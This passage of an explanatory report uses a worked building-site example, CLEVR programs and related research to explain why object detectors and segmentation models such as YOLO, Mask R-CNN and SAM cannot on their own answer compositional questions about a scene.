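# Why object detection and segmentation models cannot answer compositional questions about scenes

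## What object detectors and segmentation models produce

An object detector finds the objects in an image and gives each one a class name and a location. A segmentation model locates objects more exactly by marking the pixels that belong to each one. The best-known family of detectors is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which processes a whole image in a single pass, making it fast enough for live video. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists autonomous driving, robotics, video surveillance and augmented reality among the uses of object detection.

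Standard object detectors and segmentation models describe an image without taking a question about it as input. Many questions people have about a photograph are compositional, meaning that answering them requires combining several facts about the scene through steps such as filtering, relating, counting and comparing. For example, answering "How many people on the ladder are wearing helmets?" requires finding the people, selecting those on the ladder, then selecting those wearing helmets, and counting them.

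### A building-site photograph

Take a photograph of a building site, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, and a detector that has learned three classes: person, helmet and ladder. (COCO, the collection of everyday photographs on which most detectors train and compete, has 80 classes, and neither helmet nor ladder is among them. A site operator would have to retrain a stock model.) The detector returns six objects:

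| Object | Box (left, top, right, bottom) |
|---|---|
| person A | (100, 120, 180, 400) |
| person B | (300, 60, 370, 300) |
| person C | (480, 180, 560, 420) |
| helmet 1 | (115, 110, 165, 150) |
| helmet 2 | (490, 300, 535, 340) |
| ladder | (280, 80, 390, 420) |

Coordinates start at the top left corner, so a larger second number means lower in the picture. The letters and numerals are only for convenience. The detector returns "person" three times and "helmet" twice, with a confidence score for each box. An object list is the whole output for one image, consisting of labels, boxes or masks, and scores.

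### One pass through YOLO

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a single network that predicts every box at once. Most earlier detectors ran a classifier over many separate regions of the image. YOLO resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains an object's centre is used to detect that object. Each cell outputs two candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and a confidence score, and one set of class probabilities that both boxes share. For the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, the network's entire output is 7 × 7 × (2 × 5 + 20) = 1,470 numbers, which describe 98 candidate boxes.

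In the building-site example, each cell covers roughly 91 by 69 pixels of the original photograph. Person A's centre, at (140, 260), falls in the second column and fourth row. The centres of person C and helmet 2 both fall in the sixth column and fifth row. The 2015 design would probably have failed there, because a cell with a single set of class probabilities cannot properly label both a person and a helmet. Redmon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention flocks of birds as a hard case. Later versions relax the limit by predicting at several resolutions.

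The confidence score is based on a measure called intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. If the network proposes a second box for person A, five pixels further right and five lower, at (105, 125, 185, 405), the two boxes share 75 × 275 = 20,625 pixels and together cover 24,175, so their IoU is 0.85. Person B's box and the ladder's box appear to overlap heavily, but their IoU is only 0.40 because the ladder's box is much larger.

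In training, the target for a box's confidence is the probability that it contains an object, multiplied by its IoU with the true box. On a new image, the system multiplies the predicted confidence by the class probability, so the score combines how likely the class is with how well the box fits. A box with confidence 0.8 in a cell where "person" has probability 0.9 scores 0.72 as a person.

Two steps turn the candidates into a list. First, the system drops every box that scores below a user-set confidence threshold. A low threshold keeps more false detections and a high one drops more real objects, so the length of the list depends partly on this setting, not just on the scene. Second, non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats with the next-highest box that remains.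 With a limit of 0.5, the second box for person A is deleted. Person B and the ladder are both kept because they belong to different classes, and their IoU is also under the limit.

The newest models can skip this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two output branches. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) explains that one branch learns from many predictions per object, which provides a dense training signal, while the other learns to return each object once. Only the second branch has to run when the model is used. The output is still a list of the same form as in 2015.

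### Mask R-CNN: propose, classify, then mask

A box describes a shape only crudely. Person A's box covers 22,400 pixels, many of which show the wall behind the person. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) added masks to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector.

The first stage, a region proposal network, suggests boxes that might contain an object of any kind. At test time the system takes 300 or 1,000 of these proposals, depending on the network that extracts the image features. The second stage assigns each proposal a class and adjusts its edges. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates, and the 100 highest-scoring boxes go to the mask branch. For each box, this branch predicts one small grid of values per class, and the system uses only the grid for the class chosen by the classifier. It resizes that grid to fit the box and applies a threshold of 0.5 to decide which pixels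 belong to the object.

Much of the engineering went into aligning features with the image. The network uses a feature map coarser than the image, where one step may cover 16 pixels. A box edge at pixel 300 then falls at position 18.75 on the map. Faster R-CNN rounded such positions to whole steps, in this case 19, or pixel 304. A four-pixel error hardly affects the class label but spoils the outline. He and colleagues kept the fractional position and interpolated the features there, which improved mask accuracy by a relative 10 to 50 percent.

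This output, in which every detected object has its own mask, is usually called instance segmentation. Person B's box and the ladder's box share 15,400 pixels, and the boxes alone don't show which of those pixels are person and which are ladder. Masks resolve this by recording which object is visible at each pixel, but each mask still describes only one object.

### SAM and SAM 2: masks without names

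Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever the user indicates in an image. *Segment Anything* (2023) describes its three parts. A large image encoder runs once per image and produces reusable features. A prompt encoder converts the user's click, box or rough mask into the same kind of representation. A lightweight decoder combines the two and returns a mask in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

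A click is often ambiguous. Someone who clicks on the centre of helmet 1, at (140, 130), may mean the helmet, the head with the helmet on it, or the whole of person A. With a single output, the model would average these possibilities into a poor mask, so Mintun and colleagues had it return three masks, each with an estimate of its own IoU. None of the masks comes with a label for what it shows.

SAM's masks have no names because its training data had none. In the first stage of data collection, professional annotators outlined objects with SAM's help. Their instructions suggested choosing things they could name or describe, but the project did not collect the names. In the last stage, SAM produced masks without human help, using a 32-by-32 grid of points on each image. This yielded 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images, about 100 per image. Running the building-site photograph through the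 same procedure will produce a long list of regions, probably including rungs, sleeves and patches of wall, with no indication of which are people. Segment Anything also reports an attempt to use text prompts, which it describes as exploratory and "not entirely robust".

Combining SAM with a detector produces named masks. The detector supplies boxes and classes, and SAM draws a mask inside each box. This arrangement is still common, and its output is again the detector's list of objects, with better outlines.

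*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to video. The user marks an object in any frame, and the model returns its mask throughout the video. The model processes frames in order and keeps a memory of recent frames, earlier predictions and the user's prompts, which it uses for each new frame. An added output estimates whether the object is visible in the current frame, because a tracked object can pass behind something.

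When SAM 2 tracks several objects, it uses the same frame features for all of them but runs the memory and the mask decoder separately for each one, "without inter-object communication", as Ravi and colleagues put it. In a video of the building site, a user who marks person B and the ladder receives two independent series of masks. If B climbs down, both series may be accurate, but neither records that B climbed down the ladder.

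### What training and scoring reward

The standard measure of a detector is average precision (AP). To compute it for one class, an evaluator sorts the detections of that class from most to least confident and goes down the list. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a true object reaches a cutoff, say 0.5, and no earlier detection has matched that object. At each point on the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

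Suppose the detector returns four "person" boxes for the building site: A at 0.95, C at 0.90, a cement mixer at 0.60 and B at 0.40. After the first two detections, precision is 1 and recall is two thirds. The cement mixer lowers precision to two thirds, then B raises recall to 1 and precision to three quarters. AP is usually calculated using, at each level of recall, the highest precision at that level or any higher one, so here it is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.75, or about 0.92. If B's box is loose, with an IoU of 0.7, it counts as correct at a cutoff of 0.5 but not at 0.75, where AP drops to 0.67.

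COCO averages the result over cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.95 and over all classes, and papers often call this average mean average precision (mAP). Scores depend heavily on the cutoff. One version of Mask R-CNN scored 58.0 out of 100 for its masks at a cutoff of 0.50, 37.8 at 0.75, and 35.7 averaged over all the cutoffs.

AP also measures agreement with the annotators, which is not quite the same as mask quality. On LVIS, a dataset with many more categories than COCO, SAM scored 44.7 for masks drawn inside boxes from the detector ViTDet, while ViTDet's own masks scored 46.6. Human raters nevertheless preferred SAM's masks. Mintun and colleagues suspect that ViTDet learned the habits of the LVIS annotators when it was trained on that dataset.

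The training losses described below, which each network learns to reduce, also have no term for how one object relates to another. In the 2015 YOLO, the loss adds up squared errors in each box's position, size and confidence, and in the class probabilities, with extra weight on position and size. Mask R-CNN's loss has one term for class, one for the box and one for the mask. For YOLO26, *Label-free cell counting and viability prediction with brightfield imaging and deep learning* (2026), which trained the model to find cells under a microscope, lists two box terms and a classification term. SAM's loss compares the predicted mask with the true one.

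A detector that returned the six rows of the table exactly, with full confidence, would therefore score a perfect AP on the photograph, and adding who is standing on what could not raise the score. Redmon and colleagues begin their paper by remarking that people who glance at an image know at once what objects are in it, where they are, "and how they interact", but their output format has room only for the objects and their locations.

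The output format does not show what the network computes internally. YOLO processes the entire image when it predicts each box, and Redmon and colleagues argue that it implicitly encodes context, which would explain why it mistook background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, a competing detector at the time. A network trained on images of building sites may well use a head below a yellow patch as evidence that the patch is a helmet. If so, it has learned something about wearing. But it uses that information only to choose a label, and it outputs the label alone, so a program that receives the list of detections cannot access the information.

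### The versions current in late 2026

Ultralytics, the company behind several recent generations of YOLO, released the latest model, YOLO26, in January 2026. Ultralytics reports that the model's five sizes score between 40.9 and 57.5 mAP on COCO with duplicate removal, and less than a point lower without it. A successor, YOLO27, is in preparation. Roboflow, which has a competing detector, reports in *What Is YOLO27?* that no weights were out as of mid-September 2026, and gives a preliminary 60.4 mAP for the largest version.

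The family now covers much more than boxes. YOLO26 supports seven tasks:

- detection
- instance segmentation
- semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel without separating one person from the next
- classification of the whole image
- pose estimation, which locates body points such as shoulders and wrists
- oriented detection, with boxes that can rotate
- depth estimation

Depth is the most interesting addition for questions about a scene, because two boxes that overlap in an image may belong to objects several metres apart. The depth model returns one value for each pixel. Ultralytics states that it returns neither boxes nor masks, so a user who wants both objects and distances has to run two models and combine the results. Single-camera depth models have also tended to give only relative depth. Roboflow notes that they order pixels from near to far quite consistently,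 but that converting their values to metres requires calibration.

The current segmentation models are SAM 3 and its update SAM 3.1, which can take a short text phrase as well as clicks and boxes. Meta released SAM 3 in November 2025 together with SAM 3D. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s new image segmentation models can identify objects and people* (2025) reported that SAM 3D builds a three-dimensional version of an object or person from an image. When tracking several objects, SAM 3.1 processes them together instead of giving each its own pass. Meta calls this "global reasoning" and credits it with better accuracy in crowded scenes. The phrase could mislead, because although the shared computation helps the model keep objects apart, the output is still a mask for each object.

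Better versions miss fewer people and draw tighter outlines, which provides a better basis for any answer. Some gaps will remain at any level of accuracy. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026) says of every detector in the YOLO family that "it can only locate what it can see", so a fourth worker hidden behind the scaffolding has no row in the table.

### Two different mappings

A detector computes a function of one input:

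*f*(image) = object list

A system that answers questions computes a function of two:

*g*(image, question) = answer

YOLO and Mask R-CNN take only an image as input, so their output for a photo of a building site is the same whether the user cares about helmets, ladders or the weather. SAM can also take a click as input, but the click only selects a place in the image. Vision-language models, by contrast, take an image and text together and produce text.

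In this report, "passive" describes models of the first kind and means only that the model is given no question to answer. Robotics has an older contrast between passive and active perception, in which an active observer moves or chooses where to look. A YOLO detector on a moving robot may be part of an active system in the robotics sense and still be passive in the sense used here.

A passive model can contribute to an answer if something else does the remaining work. That takes a further function:

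*h*(object list, question) = answer

*h* might be a line of code that counts entries in the list, or a person reading it. Some researchers write the question as a functional program, a chain of simple operations that run on a description of the scene. Whatever its form, *h* takes only the list as input, not the photograph, so it can use only the information that *f* has kept.

A site manager might ask four things about the photograph:

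1. How many people are there?
2. How many of them are wearing helmets?
3. Is person B on the ladder?
4. What would happen if someone moved the ladder?

To answer the first question, *h* counts the rows labelled "person" and returns three, which is correct if the detector found every person and reported no false ones. This question is barely compositional. The second is harder than it looks, because the list has two helmets but no entry for wearing, so *h* needs a rule that assigns helmets to heads based on their coordinates. For the third, *h* has two overlapping boxes and needs a rule for whether overlap in the image means that one thing is standing on the other in the scene. The fourth is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened if something in the scene had been different. Its answer depends on what is holding person B up, and on a scene that the camera never recorded.

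## When a list of detected objects is enough to answer a question

Three problems can prevent an object detector from answering a compositional question, and they have different remedies. The detector doesn't take a question as input. It has no operations for combining the objects it finds into an answer, since non-maximum suppression compares boxes only to delete duplicates. Its output may also lack the information the answer depends on.

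A few lines of code, serving as the function *h*, can supply the question and the operations. Information missing from the list is harder to supply, because someone has to either change the detector to output more or let the program process the photograph itself. In the second case, the answer no longer comes from the list alone.

*Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 100 studies, defines a visual reasoning system, like *g*, as a function that takes an image and a question. The compositional systems it covers answer a question in steps, such as identifying an object, inferring an attribute or determining the relation between two objects, and a step may use the image again. A program that has only an object list can complete a step only if the labels, coordinates and scores are enough to determine the result.

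### A test for answerability

Write *D(I)* for the object list that a detector produces from image *I*, and *a(I)* for the true answer to some fixed question about the scene in that image. The question is answerable from *D* if images with the same list always have the same answer:

*D(I)* = *D(J)* implies *a(I)* = *a(J)*, for all images *I* and *J*

If the condition holds, a correct *h* exists. In principle, it could be an enormous table that gives the answer for every possible list. If the condition fails, there are two scenes with the same list but different true answers, which form a minimal pair. *h* gets the same input for both scenes, so it returns the same output and is wrong about at least one of them. A single minimal pair therefore proves that no program can answer the question correctly for every image from the list alone. This is also true if *h* is a large language model, since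 it would get the same input for both scenes.

Whether a list of detected objects is enough depends on what it contains. Masks or depth values can distinguish two images that have identical boxes, and adding output never makes an answerable question unanswerable. It also depends on which images the question is asked about. A rule for answering from the list that fails in a warehouse full of hanging helmets may never fail on a site where every helmet is either on a head or on the ground.

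Two different scenes can also produce the same photograph. If a worker's chin strap fastens on the side facing away from the camera, the photograph does not show whether it is fastened, so the detector is not at fault for missing it. A pair of scenes reveals a weakness in the detector only when the photographs differ visibly but the lists of detected objects are the same.

### Who is wearing a helmet?

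Suppose person A in the building-site photograph is wearing helmet 1, person B has no helmet, and person C is carrying helmet 2 under one arm. The correct answer to "How many people are wearing helmets?" is 1.

The simplest rule counts the helmets whose boxes overlap a person's box. Helmet 1 overlaps A and helmet 2 overlaps C, so the rule returns 2, counting carried helmets as worn.

A better rule counts a helmet only if the centre of its box lies in the top fifth of a person's box, because people wear helmets on their heads. A's box runs from 120 to 400 vertically, so its top fifth ends at 176. The centre of helmet 1 is at (140, 130), so that helmet counts. C's box runs from 180 to 420, so its top fifth ends at 228. The centre of helmet 2 is at 320 vertically, at about C's hip, so that helmet doesn't count. The rule returns the correct answer, 1, using only the coordinates in the list.

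In a second scene, A is bareheaded, and helmet 1 hangs on a wall hook directly behind A's head. The helmet is wider than the head, so it shows above and on both sides. Its box is still (115, 110, 165, 150), and A has not moved. The list of detected objects is therefore the same as before, and the rule still returns 1, but the true answer is 0. No other rule that uses only labels and boxes can be right about both scenes in this minimal pair, because it would receive the same input for each.

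Masks would distinguish this pair, because the mask of a worn helmet is a solid cap and the mask of a helmet partly hidden by a head is an arch. But a helmet dangling on a cord in front of A's forehead could cover the same pixels as one that A is wearing, and then the masks would match too. A depth map might show that the dangling helmet is closer to the camera, and a person looking at the photograph would probably notice the cord.

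More practically, a site operator can retrain the detector with the classes "head with helmet" and "bare head". The two scenes then give different lists, and counting the "head with helmet" rows answers the question if the detector labels heads correctly. This works because the new classes add the missing information to the output, but it helps only with the question the operator planned for.

If the manager next asks how many of the workers are wearing yellow helmets, the new list can't answer, because it has no entry for colour. Repainting one helmet gives a simple minimal pair, since it can change the answer without changing the list. The building-site list also has no entry for what a person is doing, what a ladder is made of, or whether a helmet is cracked. A program can't calculate these attributes from the boxes, though it can guess. If 60 percent of worn helmets are yellow and the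 list gives no clue to which ones, guessing "yellow" for a single helmet is right 60 percent of the time.

### How often the list is enough

A program that is right 99 percent of the time may be good enough, and a minimal pair does not reveal how often the awkward case turns up. Helmets do not often hang behind people's heads. The more useful quantity is the highest accuracy that any program could reach from the list:

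best accuracy = average over lists *D* of [ the largest probability *P(a | D)* of any answer *a* ]

For each list, the best program returns the answer that is most often true of the scenes that produce that list. Its accuracy is the average probability of that answer across lists, weighted by how often each list occurs. If the question is answerable from the list, the most likely answer always has probability 1, so the program's accuracy is also 1.

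This version is necessary because the output is so precise. A 640-by-480 photograph has room for about 24 billion different boxes with corners on the pixel grid, and six boxes can be placed in more than 10⁶² ways, even without counting mask outlines or confidence scores. Two real photographs will therefore almost never give exactly the same list, and a collection of a million photographs would probably contain no minimal pair. A table with a million rows would then answer every question about the collection perfectly but be useless for the next photograph. The strict test is still correct as a statement about all possible images, but it cannot be run on a data set.

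What a researcher can do is group similar lists and estimate the probabilities within each group. Here is an invented example for the question of whether one particular worker is wearing a helmet:

| Where the list has a helmet | Share of cases | Likeliest answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top fifth of the worker's box | 40% | yes | 0.95 |
| Lower in the worker's box | 10% | no | 0.90 |
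| Nowhere in the worker's box | 50% | no | 0.98 |

The best accuracy possible with these groups is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.96. A program that used the exact coordinates or mask outlines could do better, since an arch-shaped mask suggests that the helmet is behind the head. Confidence scores might also help, because the network computes them from the image rather than from the finished boxes.

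An accuracy of 96 percent per worker sounds high, but a question that combines several facts multiplies the risk. To judge three workers correctly, the program has to be right three times, which happens in about 88 percent of cases if the errors are independent. With ten workers it is about 66 percent. (The count will be right slightly more often, since two opposite errors cancel.)

### CLEVR, where the list is always enough

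*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is a diagnostic test for networks that answer questions about images, in which a description of the scene is guaranteed to contain the answer. It has 100,000 computer-rendered images and about a million automatically generated questions. Each image shows three to ten objects, and each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. The generator prevents objects from intersecting, keeps each one at least partly visible, and leaves a margin between their centres so that "left" and "right" are clear.

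Each image comes with a scene graph, which records every object's attributes and its position on the ground, with edges for the relations left, right, in front and behind. Each question comes with a functional program that runs on the graph. "How many red things are there?" becomes

`count(filter_color(red, scene()))`

which is read from the inside out. `scene` returns all the objects, `filter_color` keeps the red ones, and `count` returns how many are left.

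A longer question, "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", becomes

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

Johnson and colleagues run the program on a scene with a grey cylinder, a large brown cube at the back and a small brown cube at the front. The inner filter finds the cylinder, and `unique` checks that there is exactly one. `relate` returns everything behind the cylinder, which is just the large cube. The outer filter selects cubes, so it keeps the large cube, and `query_color` returns brown.

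The questions come from 90 families. Each family pairs one program template with about four English phrasings, and the generator fills the blanks with values such as "red" or "metal". Filling them at random would produce many bad questions. Some would be ill-posed, such as one about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when several cubes are to its right. Others would include an unnecessary phrase, such as "to the right of the sphere" when the scene has only one cube. The generator searches for values that avoid both problems, runs the program on the scene graph to get the answer, and discards some questions so that no answer in a family is much more common than the others.

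Since every answer is the output of a program that ran on the scene graph, every CLEVR question is answerable from the graph by construction. Johnson and colleagues point out that the graph could replace the vision part of a question-answering system with "perfect sight". An ordinary detector provides much less. Suppose that it has learned the three shapes as its classes and returns labelled boxes:

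| CLEVR function | Can it run on labels and boxes? |
|---|---|
| `scene`, `count`, `exist`, and, or, comparing two numbers | Yes |
| Filter by shape, query the shape, find the same shape | Yes |
| The same functions for size | Partly: a small box may hold a small object or a distant large one |
| The same functions for colour and material | No |
| `relate` (left, right, in front, behind) | Only through a rule, since CLEVR defines direction on the ground and boxes lie in the image |

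The operations that combine facts all run, but the functions that read facts fail when those facts are missing from the detector's output. The helmet question has the same structure and would be written as `count(filter_wearing(helmet, filter_class(person, scene())))`. Everything in that program is routine except `filter_wearing`, which has no column to read. The top-fifth rule was a substitute for that column. NS-VQA, a later system, used a network to fill in the missing CLEVR attributes from the pixels before it ran programs of this kind.

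A system can answer a question correctly without the information that every step needs. In the scene with the two brown cubes, deleting the cylinder and the relation from the program leaves "What color is the cube?" The answer is still brown because both cubes are brown, so a system with no information about which objects are behind others would get the original question right. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest program that still gives the right answer the effective question, and for many questions it is much shorter than the original program. Test scores can therefore overstate how complete a list of detected objects is.

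### Why not add a label for every description?

If adding the class "head with helmet" solved one problem, a detector with enough classes might solve the others too. CLEVR is small enough that we can calculate how many classes this would take.

A description of one object can mention or leave out each attribute. That gives four options for shape (three shapes or none), three for size, three for material and nine for colour, so 4 × 3 × 3 × 9 = 324 descriptions, from the plain "thing" to "small red metal cube". A detector could manage 324 classes. Johnson and colleagues, however, also ask about objects described by their relation to another object, such as "the red cube left of the metal sphere". One of four relations and a description of the second object multiply the total by 4 × 324 = 1,296:

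| Relation steps | Example | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | red cube | 324 |
| 1 | red cube left of a metal sphere | 419,904 |
| 2 | red cube left of a metal sphere behind a cylinder | 544,195,584 |

These numbers come from a world with 15 attribute values and four relations. A program needs only those 19 items and about two dozen functions to express all of the descriptions, and it can add a third step without retraining.

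The labels would also overlap. A small red metal cube fits 16 of the 324 simple descriptions, including "red cube", "metal thing" and "small thing". In a scene with ten objects, it could fit as many as 4,608 of the descriptions with one relation (16 descriptions of the cube × 9 neighbours × 16 descriptions of each neighbour × 2 relations that hold with each). A detector that returns one class per box would have to return thousands of classes for that cube. "Are there more cubes than red things?" would still need a program, because a label describes one object and this question compares two sets.

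Attributes on their own are much easier to handle. A detector with separate outputs for shape, size, material and colour needs only 15 output values to cover all 324 descriptions. This design is sensible if the relevant attributes are known in advance, but outside CLEVR they often are not.

Even with a list of attributes, a *learned* program may not combine them properly. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, held back 20 percent of the possible combinations of properties in three CLEVR-like worlds and trained networks to answer questions about scenes built from the rest. One network received the true properties of every visible object instead of an image. It answered almost perfectly when the test scenes used familiar combinations. On new combinations, it was still almost perfect in one world after training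 on the most varied scenes, but its accuracy dropped notably when training had covered fewer combinations. A hand-written filter would work equally well on new and familiar combinations, so the missing operations are easier to supply as code than by training.

### Ullman's visual routines

The argument against having a detector for every relation is older than modern object detection. In *Visual Routines*, an MIT AI Laboratory memo later published as a journal article in 1984, Ullman (1983) asked how people perceive spatial relations so easily. He proposed that the visual system has a fixed set of basic operations and combines them into sequences, or routines, as a task requires. Candidate operations included shifting the focus of processing, tracing a boundary, marking a location, and spreading activation from a point until it reaches an edge.

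The main example, which Ullman discusses at length in *Visual Cognition and Visual Routines* (1996), is judging whether a small X is inside or outside a closed curve. People can tell at a glance unless the curve is very convoluted. A common theory at the time was that vision works through a hierarchy of feature detectors, in which units for edges feed units for corners, and so on up to whole objects. Ullman argued that elementary detectors do not seem to combine into an "inside" detector, because inside is not a shape. The curve can take any form and the X can be anywhere, so there are far too many cases to store.

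A procedure can determine whether the X is inside the curve in all of these figures. One method draws a ray from the X to a point far outside the curve and counts how many times it crosses the curve. The X is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. This fails if the curve has a gap or if other curves lie in the way. Another method "colours" outward from the X, stops at boundaries, and checks whether the colour reaches the far edge of the picture. It works in more cases, but Ullman did not think it fully matched human performance, because its running time grows with the size of the figure, while the time people take hardly does.

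The example shows the difference between missing information and missing operations. A perfect mask of the curve and a perfect box for the X contain all the information needed for the answer, but a segmenter that returned both would still leave the routine to do all the computation that produces it.

Ullman also anticipated the argument about the number of compound labels. People can handle relations that somebody has just made up, such as whether the green and red elements lie on the same side of a vertical line, which no stock of ready-made detectors would include. The brain also couldn't plausibly have a separate "inside" module for every location in the visual field, as it has many copies of the machinery for detecting line orientation. Ullman therefore proposed shared operations that can be recombined into new routines. CLEVR's programs have the same design, with functions in place of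 the visual operations.

CLEVR's functions run on a finished description of the scene, whereas Ullman's routines run on early visual representations, which are still close to the image. A routine can therefore search for something that no detector has labelled. For example, it could trace the cord the helmet hangs from, which a program restricted to the object list cannot do.

### The visual Turing test

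By 2015 object detectors had improved a great deal, but some researchers thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman et al., 2015) observed that the usual tests scored systems on detecting and locating objects, while people can tell a story about a picture. Donald Geman complained in Vice's *Eye Robot: The Turing Test for Computer Vision* that many competitions came down to how well a system could "put a box around bicycles or cars or people".

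Their alternative is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about a photograph of a street. The questions first establish that an object exists, then ask about its properties, and then about its relations to objects already identified. In an example from Brown University (2015), where some of the researchers worked, the questions ask whether there is a person in part of the picture, whether there is another, and whether the two are talking. A human operator supplies the right answers and throws out ambiguous questions that the photograph can't settle, such as whether someone is carrying something when most of that person's body is hidden.

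The program that generates the questions uses statistics from annotated photographs to pick ones for which yes and no are roughly equally likely, given all the earlier questions and their correct answers. By the time it asks whether two people are talking, the system under test has been told that both of them exist. The most likely answer in the best-accuracy formula still has a probability of about one half until the system extracts more from the image. The earlier answers are not exactly equivalent to an object list, because they give only rough locations, and precise boxes might show that the two people are standing face to face.

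Brown University also reported that solving the problem with more labels would be very difficult. Detectors learn from images in which people have marked the objects, and the training set would need every contextual attribute marked as well.

### The features inside the network

All of this concerns only the detector's output. The network's internal features, the arrays of numbers from which it computes boxes and labels, may well record that a helmet is on a head or that the helmet is yellow.

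The objection is correct about the detector's internal features, *Z(I)*. The detector computes the list from them, so two images with the same features have the same list. Any question answerable from the list is therefore answerable from the features, and the best possible accuracy from the features is at least as high as from the list. The minimal pair with the hanging helmet does not show that these features are insufficient, because the two photographs differ and their features probably do too.

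Question-answering systems once worked from a list of detected objects. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built on the detector Faster R-CNN, which was trained to recognise 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes. For each region the detector picked out, the system kept the 2,048 internal numbers describing it and discarded the predicted label. A second network encoded the question, used it to weight the regions by relevance, and chose among 3,129 possible answers. The system scored 63.2 percent on a standard set of questions about photographs, against 59.4 percent for the best version that used features from an image classifier. On questions with a number as the answer, the scores were 42.8 and 37.7 percent. A combination of 30 such networks won the 2017 challenge on that data set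 with about 70 percent.

It would be natural to conclude that finding objects accurately is what helped. Jiang, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering*, took the idea apart. They trained the detector as before, but when it came to answering questions they dropped the boxes and used the features from a plain grid over the whole image. Accuracy fell only from 64.3 to 63.6 percent. They then changed the training so that each grid position had to summarise its own area:

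| Features given to the answering network | Detector's average precision | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Regions from the original detector | 4.07 | 64.29% |
| Grid from the original detector | 4.07 | 63.64% |
| Grid from the modified detector | 2.90 | 64.37% |
| Grid from an image classifier | – | 60.76% |

Precision is low in every row, probably because the 1,600 classes include near-duplicates such as "man" and "guy". The modified network was clearly worse at detecting objects but gave slightly better answers. Skipping the region steps also cut the time per image from 889 to 18 milliseconds.

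Attributes mattered more than boxes. When Jiang and colleagues removed attributes from the detector's training, the answers were no more accurate than those from a detector trained on COCO, which has only object labels and had scored about two points below the original detector. They also trained the image features and the answering network together on questions and answers, without using boxes at any stage. With one further component, this system reached 66.6 percent, compared with 66.1 for the region features on the same test. These systems are old and the differences are small, but the comparisons are well controlled. They suggest that a detector's features help answer questions to the extent that they were trained to encode more than object names and positions.

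SAM is a useful case because it learned from masks without names. In *Segment Anything*, Kirillov and colleagues averaged the model's internal features over each mask and looked for the most similar masks in the same image. The matches had some resemblance in shape and meaning, which the paper describes as imperfect and preliminary. *Unbiased Semantic Decoding* gives a less favorable assessment.

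*Unbiased Semantic Decoding with Vision Foundation Models for Few-shot Segmentation* (2025) describes the limited semantic information in SAM's features as a weakness of systems built on them. It compensates by adding features from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions.

Using internal features also means building a different system. Someone has to train a network that takes both the features and the question as input, which makes the detector one component of a question-answering model. Dividing the features by object can still help that model. Kapl and colleagues compared 256 feature vectors spread over the image with seven vectors that each tend to capture one object or the background. In the CLEVR-like world with textured objects, a small answering network scored 6 to 12 points higher on new combinations when it used the seven vectors. With a larger answering network, the advantage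 mostly disappeared, and on the easiest version the 256 vectors were ahead by 3 points.

Current vision-language models also depend on what information their image features keep. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested all 210 combinations of 70 vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into features, and three small language models. Answer quality correlated only moderately with how well a simple classifier could recognise images from an encoder's features, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59. It correlated much more strongly, at 0.82 to 0.90, with a measure of whether images with similar features also had captions that the language model represented similarly.

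## Spatial relations: what boxes and masks leave out

The site manager's third question, "Is person B on the ladder?", asks about a spatial relation between two objects. Spatial questions use similar words but differ in the information they need:

| Question | Needed in addition to labels and boxes |
|---|---|
| Is A to the left of B in the picture? | Nothing |
| Is C closer to the camera than A? | Depth |
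| Is B on the ladder? | Contact and support |
| Is B to A's left? | A's position and orientation on the ground |

### Relations that follow from coordinates

A box (left, top, right, bottom) has its centre at *cx* = (left + right) / 2 and *cy* = (top + bottom) / 2. For two objects X and Y:

- X is left of Y in the image if *cx*(X) < *cx*(Y), and right of it if the inequality is reversed.
- X is above Y in the image if *cy*(X) < *cy*(Y), because larger numbers are lower in the picture.
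- The width of their overlap is the smaller right edge minus the larger left edge, and its height is the smaller bottom edge minus the larger top edge. If either is negative, the boxes do not overlap.
- The share of X inside Y is the overlap's area divided by X's area.

In the building-site photograph, A's centre is at 140 horizontally and B's is at 335, so A is left of B. B's box shares 15,400 pixels with the ladder's box, or 92 percent of B's box. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes an annotation tool that automatically generates questions and answers about such spatial relations, including which object is nearest to another and how objects are ordered from top to bottom.

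These relations hold in the image but may not hold in the scene. B's centre is higher in the picture than C's, but B is not above C in the way a lamp is above a table. In *Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations between Objects?*, Wen, Jayaraman and Gao (2024) define "above" more strictly. The upper object must be higher along the direction of gravity, in line with the lower one, and not touching it.

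### Nearer and farther

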